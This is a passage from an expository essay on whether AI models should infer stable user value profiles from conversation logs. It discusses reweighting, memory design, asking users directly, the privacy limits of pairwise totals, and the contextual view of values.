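Survey researchers often correct an unbalanced sample by *reweighting*, or counting some responses more than others. For advice to make up half the mix, each of Cara's advice conversations would need to count as much as 49 of her coding conversations. With the same task categories, reweighting gives the same answer as standardisation, but it is more flexible because a researcher can balance the task, the hour and the device together.

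Large weights make an estimate depend on little data. By a standard formula that Koo and colleagues also use for their value profiles, 1,000 of Cara's conversations would be only as informative as about 78 equally weighted ones. Her 30% for family would have a standard error of about 5.5 percentage points, and a single bad week with her parents could noticeably change the estimate.

If Cara had never asked for advice, her logs would contain no advice conversations to reweight, and a rate taken from other users might not fit her. Reweighting is therefore least useful for people whose logs cover the smallest part of their lives.

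### Recording gaps and asking

A profile can show "no data" for such a value, as Koo and colleagues' profiles do. Their profiles also give more weight to more revealing conversations, with the most revealing counting five times as much as the least. An assistant's memory could record the context of a request too. The note "Asked for shorter product titles in March" is less likely to make the assistant write too short a eulogy than "User values conciseness". *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) takes a related approach. It reorganizes the usual flat list of notes, without deleting any, so that notes from one part of a person's life have less effect on answers about another.

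When logs don't show what a user cares about, only the user can supply that information. An assistant helping someone choose a care home could ask whether being close by matters more than the monthly cost. The answer would be about that decision, so the assistant wouldn't have to guess from the person's coding requests, though the question itself can influence the answer.

Questions also interrupt people who came to get something done. They are worth asking when different answers would lead to different advice. If the nearest care home is also the cheapest, the assistant doesn't need to ask whether distance or price matters more.

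Users can also say how they want an assistant to use what it remembers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had people compare answers that used memories in different ways, instead of assuming that more personal answers are better. Researchers using this method might learn, for example, that people welcome a reminder of their allergies but not of their divorce.

### Why two attributes at a time are not enough

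All of these corrections except asking require knowing who voiced which value in which task. The privacy rules in Huang and colleagues' study prevent this, because by default their system reports only totals that relate two attributes, such as users' values and Claude's values.

Suppose Dina and Farid each have 100 conversations about holidays and 100 about job offers. The table shows the number of conversations in which family is voiced as a value, under two possible versions of the facts.

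| | Dina, holidays | Dina, job offers | Farid, holidays | Farid, job offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 50 | 0 | 30 | 20 |
| Version 2 | 40 | 10 | 40 | 10 |

In both versions, each person voices family 50 times, and family comes up 80 times with holidays and 20 times with job offers. The totals by person and value, by task and value, and by person and task are identical. But the two people respond to the tasks very differently in version 1 and identically in version 2. If a researcher standardised to a mix with 80% holidays, the rate of voicing family would be 40% for Dina and 28% for Farid in version 1, but 34% for both in version 2. The researcher can't tell from the pairwise totals which result is right.

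In one analysis, Huang and colleagues studied users' values, Claude's values and response type together. They drew a new sample of 1.5 million conversations, sorted the subjective ones by response type, and analyzed each group separately. This is feasible with seven response types, but sorting by person would create a huge number of tiny groups, which the privacy rules are meant to keep out of the results.

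A company could do the person-level calculations inside its private system and publish only a summary. For example, it could report the correlation across 10,000 people between users' rates for family in one task and their rates in another. That would reveal a good deal about how stable voiced values are without exposing anyone's profile.

### The case for doing without a profile

This work may be unnecessary if assistants don't need a stable profile. On a *contextual view*, the values that fit a task are the right guide for that task. The shop owner's titles should be clear and easy to find, and her father's eulogy should be warm, regardless of what she values in other parts of her life.

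This view is attractive partly because it matches how people live. The researcher who wants classical methods with Dr. Chen and computational ones with Dr. Park isn't confused, and averaging the two preferences would help neither paper. Koo and colleagues argue that we shouldn't automatically treat the values someone expresses in one relationship as a noisy measurement of an underlying trait. Huang and colleagues cite the idea that values take concrete form in particular situations, and note that even "autonomy" means different things for a patient and for a team at work.

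The contextual view also avoids the worst errors in the benchmarks. If an assistant has no note that someone likes rhythmic music, it can't act on that note when the person wants to sleep. The assistant also collects less private information, and people can still say what they want when the usual answer doesn't suit them.

Forgetting can also make an assistant less helpful. A vegetarian who asks for a dinner menu, for example, shouldn't have to mention meat every time. Pulipaka and colleagues tested giving models only the notes whose text resembled the request. The strictest version reduced the notes' unwanted influence from 50% of cases to none, but it raised failures to use helpful notes from 20% to 97%.

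A defender of the contextual view can fairly reply that similar wording is a poor test of whether a note fits the context. When another model chose the notes, unwanted influence fell to 31%, while failures to use helpful notes rose only from 19% to 27%. Claude Opus 4.5 did even better without any filter, at 18% and 2% respectively. These tests mostly concern facts and preferences, so they are better evidence for remembering that someone is vegetarian than for scoring how much they value tradition.

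### Decisions that cross contexts

The contextual view works less well for decisions that span several parts of life. Huang and colleagues give the example of a college student who asks for career advice and must balance financial security, personal fulfillment and family expectations. All three fit the task, so the assistant can't use fit to decide how much weight to give each. If it falls back on what most students want, it treats this student as average.

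The student needs priorities that extend beyond one context, but that is a weak argument for inferring them from old conversations about essays and spreadsheets. Because the student is present, an assistant can lay out the trade-off and ask. The student probably has more to say about the conflict than any log contains, and may still be working out what matters most.

Asking about someone's priorities is harder when they delegate work for months. An AI agent that manages a lawyer's calendar might accept a 6 p.m. call because the client is free then. Each such choice is reasonable for a scheduling task, and her family doesn't seem relevant to any one of them, but together they could make her miss most dinners with her children by spring.

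Yun and colleagues warn that misrepresenting people's values becomes riskier as agents act more independently. Pulipaka and colleagues did not study agents that plan and use tools, so the failure rates they report may not apply to such agents. These agents seem to need some lasting guidance, but a person can give it directly instead of relying on an inferred profile. The lawyer could tell the agent to book at most one evening call a week and to show her the pattern every month. She can check and change a rule like that much more easily than a score of 4.2 out of 5 for family.

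Work and private values can also conflict within one request. Suppose Ben's employer wants him to write advertisements for high-interest loans, and Ben once told the assistant, late at night, that debt had ruined his brother. Under the contextual view, the assistant would not mention the brother. That seems right while Ben is writing the advertisement, because his manager may be looking at the screen and Ben may already have decided how to handle the conflict.

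It seems wrong if Ben asks whether to accept a promotion to run the loan campaign. He is then asking whether to do something, not how to do it, but a rule based on the type of task would treat both requests alike because they are about work. The assistant could ask if anything outside work matters to the decision, and leave it to him whether to mention his brother.
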